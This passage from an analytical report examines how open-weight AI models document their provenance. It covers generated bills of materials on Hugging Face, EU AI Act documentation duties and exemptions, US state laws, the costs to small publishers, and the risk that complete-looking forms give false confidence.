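| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, test metrics, information about training | 0% |

The required fields were complete because the publisher doesn't have to supply them. They describe the bill itself, and the generator creates the serial number, fills in the format and can take the model's name from the web address. A model with an empty card would therefore still get a valid bill. Similarly, all but 211 of the bills had only placeholder text in the description field.

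This also inflates the generator's completeness score, which averaged 54.3 out of 100. The score combines five categories worth 20, 20, 20, 30 and 10 points. If a bill had the lowest share that the study recorded in every category, it would get

20 × 1.00 + 20 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.715 + 30 × 0.06 + 10 × 0.50 = 49.1

A 5% penalty for missing important fields lowers this to 46.6, the lowest score in the study. The highest was 68.7. Nearly half of the points are practically automatic, so a score of 50 doesn't show that the publisher has done half the work.

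The zeros in the last row probably err in the opposite direction. Hugging Face's standard card template has sections for uses and evaluation, so it is hard to believe that none of 97,940 cards described an intended use or reported a test metric. The generator more likely failed to recognise the passages. Some of the empty fields, such as "informationAboutTraining", have SPDX names although the tool writes CycloneDX, which suggests that the fields were not fully translated between the two formats. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction logic may have affected the results. They inspected 100 bills by hand, but only to confirm that their software had copied the scores correctly.

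When a model's card named both a paper and a dataset, 49% of the bills of materials listed technical limitations, compared with 7% when the card named neither. Publishers who document one aspect of a model tend to document others, and the generator can't supply information that publishers never documented.

For provenance, the most serious gap is that the list of fields includes neither a parent model nor a file hash. The package address can contain a commit identifier, which would identify the exact version, but the study recorded only whether the field had a value. Many of the 269 bills with the top score described quantized copies of well-known models. A link to the original weights matters most for these releases, but including one does not raise the score.

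### The EU's documentation duties

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

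Providers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Google, IBM, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, so they must show compliance another way.

Two fields in the code's *Model Documentation Form* deal directly with provenance. Under "Model authenticity", developers must provide evidence of the model's origin, such as a secure hash, but only "where available". Regulators can see this field, but companies building on the model can't. Under "Model dependencies", developers must give the name and version of any general-purpose model that the new one modifies, or enter "N/A" if there is none, which removes the ambiguity of an empty tag. Both regulators and those companies can see this field, but a name and version don't identify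 exactly which files the developer started from.

Another field covers the type of chip and the number of days it ran, information that Unemployment Labs tried to recover from Chinese models' weights. Only the AI Office receives the detailed figures.

The provider completes the form itself. The code's rules, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, require the provider to control the quality of the information, protect it from unintended changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. They don't require a signature. Regulators see the form only if they request it, but companies building on the model should get their part without asking.

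### Why many open-weight models are exempt

The AI Act exempts many open-weight models from the duties that would produce this form. A provider doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights, architecture and usage information public. It must still provide the copyright policy and training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

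The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not count a licence as "free and open-source" if it bans commercial use, or if it requires extra permission once a service has a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do. Charging for the model also ends the exemption for open-source models. As a result, the provider of a model under a restrictive licence may have to document more than the provider of a freely licensed one.

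The Commission granted the exemption because it considers a public model already transparent. It still requires the training summary because open weights reveal little about the data. This second reason also applies to lineage. Rio's weights and architecture were public from the first day, but readers learned of its link to Nex-N2-Pro only because Nex-AGI compared the numbers.

Most derivatives also fall below a second threshold. As a rough guide, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If nobody outside the original developer can estimate the computing power used for the original, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion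 tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, around one seven-hundredth of the lower limit.

A merge like IplanRio's would fall far below the threshold. The Commission currently expects few modifications to meet it and may change its approach. The threshold makes sense for judging risk, since small changes usually leave a model's abilities much the same, but it is a poor guide to whether a derivative needs a record of its parent models.

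Enforcement capacity is limited too. Just before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The AI Office can get some leads from outsiders. 高 describes three channels that opened with the new powers: one for public complaints, one for companies that find a provider's documentation inadequate, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

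### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report with the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, and summaries of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published safety framework. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These publications help readers judge a developer's safety claims, but the laws don't require a hash of the weights or the names of parent models, and they don't cover small publishers such as IplanRio.

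### Who stands behind each document

| Instrument | Who fills it in | File hash | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card and hub tags | Publisher | Only through the commit identifier | Usually nobody | Interested readers |
| CycloneDX or SPDX bill | Publisher, or anyone with a generator | Optional | Optional | Software, for format only |
| Model Openness Framework | Developer | No | Nobody | Interested readers |
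| C2PA manifest | Publisher's software | Yes | Publisher | Software, for hash and signature |
| EU documentation form | Provider | "Where available", for regulators | Nobody | AI Office, on request |
| SB 53 and RAISE publications | Large developers | No | Nobody | State authorities |
| Signed manifest | Publisher's software | Yes | Publisher | Downloader's software |
| Training attestation | Training platform | Yes, for inputs and outputs | Developer or hardware | Anyone who can verify the signature |

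The next table applies the seven criteria. "Yes" means a properly completed example gives downloaders good evidence. "Partly" means the evidence is incomplete, optional or available only to some readers. The row for bills of materials covers those people can generate from public pages today, and the row for attestations assumes trusted hardware.

| Instrument | Identity | Integrity | Reliability | Accuracy | Links | Custody | Durability |
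|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card and hub tags | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Generated bill of materials | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Model Openness Framework | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| C2PA manifest | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| EU documentation form | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
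| SB 53 and RAISE publications | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Signed manifest | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Training attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Model cards get "Partly" for identity and integrity because Git keeps each version of a card and ties it to the weights. They don't get "Yes" because the publisher can erase that history, and a reader who hasn't saved the commit identifier has nothing to compare the current version against.

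Both bill of materials formats have fields for hashes. A signed bill with hashes of every file and of the parent models would match a signed manifest on identity and integrity, and would do better at linking a model to its parents. The generator could produce much of such a bill without help from publishers, because Hugging Face already stores a SHA-256 hash for each large weight file.

The EU form gets "Partly" for accuracy because the Commission can evaluate the model itself and compare the results with the documentation. The threat of fines also gives providers a strong reason to be careful. However, the form isn't fully reliable, because providers run their own quality controls and nobody outside the provider may ever read a form that no regulator requests. Its ten-year retention rule is better than anything hubs offer, but it depends on the provider still existing.

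The Model Openness Framework gets "Partly" for accuracy because its highest class lets outsiders check a developer's claims but doesn't show whether anyone has. C2PA gets "Partly" for custody because each tool that changes a file can add a signed entry, but a converter who doesn't use C2PA leaves a gap in the record. Hardware-signed attestations prove which program ran on which data, but even they don't get "Yes" for accuracy because they leave most of the model card's other claims untested.

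### Cost to small publishers

The most practical objection to stricter requirements is the work they would take. The recommended lengths in the EU form add up to about 3,000 words. Google could manage that easily, but it is a lot for a student who has fine-tuned a model over a weekend. Erfan and colleagues count 1,145,805 Hugging Face repositories created in 2025. An hour of paperwork for each would have taken one person about 570 years of full-time work. Longpre and colleagues attribute about a third of recent downloads to models from unaffiliated users, who have no compliance department. Some of these users would probably stop publishing, or publish where nobody enforces the rules.

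Tiered duties would reduce this burden. Use is highly concentrated, with 2,875 models accounting for almost half of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues recorded. Rules could require full training records and independently checked tests for models like these, and much less for others. The tiers could follow CoSAI's three maturity levels: a signature on the files, then signatures linked to those of the parent models, then signed statements about training and testing.

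Popularity is an awkward trigger, though, because a developer can't go back and record a training run once the model is popular. The lowest tier therefore has to include whatever can't be reconstructed later. For a derivative, that means the hashes of the released files, the commit identifiers of the parents, and the operation that produced the files from the parents. A developer who trains a model could add hashes of the data and of a few checkpoints.

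Software that merges or quantizes a model already has this information, so it could write the record without input from the publisher. This would help most with the groups that convert models in bulk. One of them, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than any other publisher. If a few such groups changed their scripts, a large share of quantized copies would have proper records. Lu and colleagues similarly argue for dividing the work, with hubs maintaining the facts about files and licences, paper authors stating how a repository relates to their paper, and libraries grading the evidence.

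Inferring missing information is less dependable. Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers to predict missing tags from a model's configuration file and its other tags. The predictions were 97.7% accurate for the model type and 91.3% for the task. After applying the classifiers to 167,089 models with missing information, the researchers could trace 131,788 chains from parent to child, with the method of derivation at each step, up from 31,795.

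Such predictions would save time if they appeared at upload as suggestions the publisher could correct. But they are still guesses, and a predicted licence doesn't give anyone permission if the author never chose one. The classifier also wouldn't have found Rio's missing parent, because Rio's two parents share an architecture.

### Trade secrets

Developers also object that detailed records would help their competitors. This is a serious concern for training data, filtering rules and the settings of an expensive training run. The AI Act already allows for it by requiring regulators to keep what they receive confidential. Some answers on the EU form also come in two versions. For example, the AI Office gets the number of parameters to two significant figures, while companies building on the model get a broad range.

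The argument is much weaker for the basic facts of provenance. Anyone can compute the hash of a public weight file, so publishing it reveals nothing new. Naming an open-weight parent may embarrass a company that advertised its model as home-grown, but many licences require it to credit the parent anyway. For data that must stay private, a developer can publish only a root hash and let an auditor see the files later under a confidentiality agreement.

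### False confidence in complete forms

Stricter rules could also make records look better without making them more accurate. If a hub refused uploads with empty fields, many publishers would type whatever the form accepted. The bills of materials show a similar pattern. Nearly every file has a description, but only one in every 464 has useful content. Erfan and colleagues warn users not to assume a bill is complete just because it exists. A false entry can do more harm than an empty one, because a reader who sees a named parent model has less reason to look for another.

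This is a good argument against long compulsory forms, but not against hashes and commit identifiers, which software can check in seconds. For the remaining fields, a hub could accept "unknown" and show whether each value came from the publisher, a conversion tool, a classifier or an independent test. The record that Lu and colleagues propose already grades evidence of descent in a similar way. A hub could also pick a few hundred popular derivatives at random each month and compare their weights with those of their declared parents, which would give publishers some reason to expect that false entries would be found.
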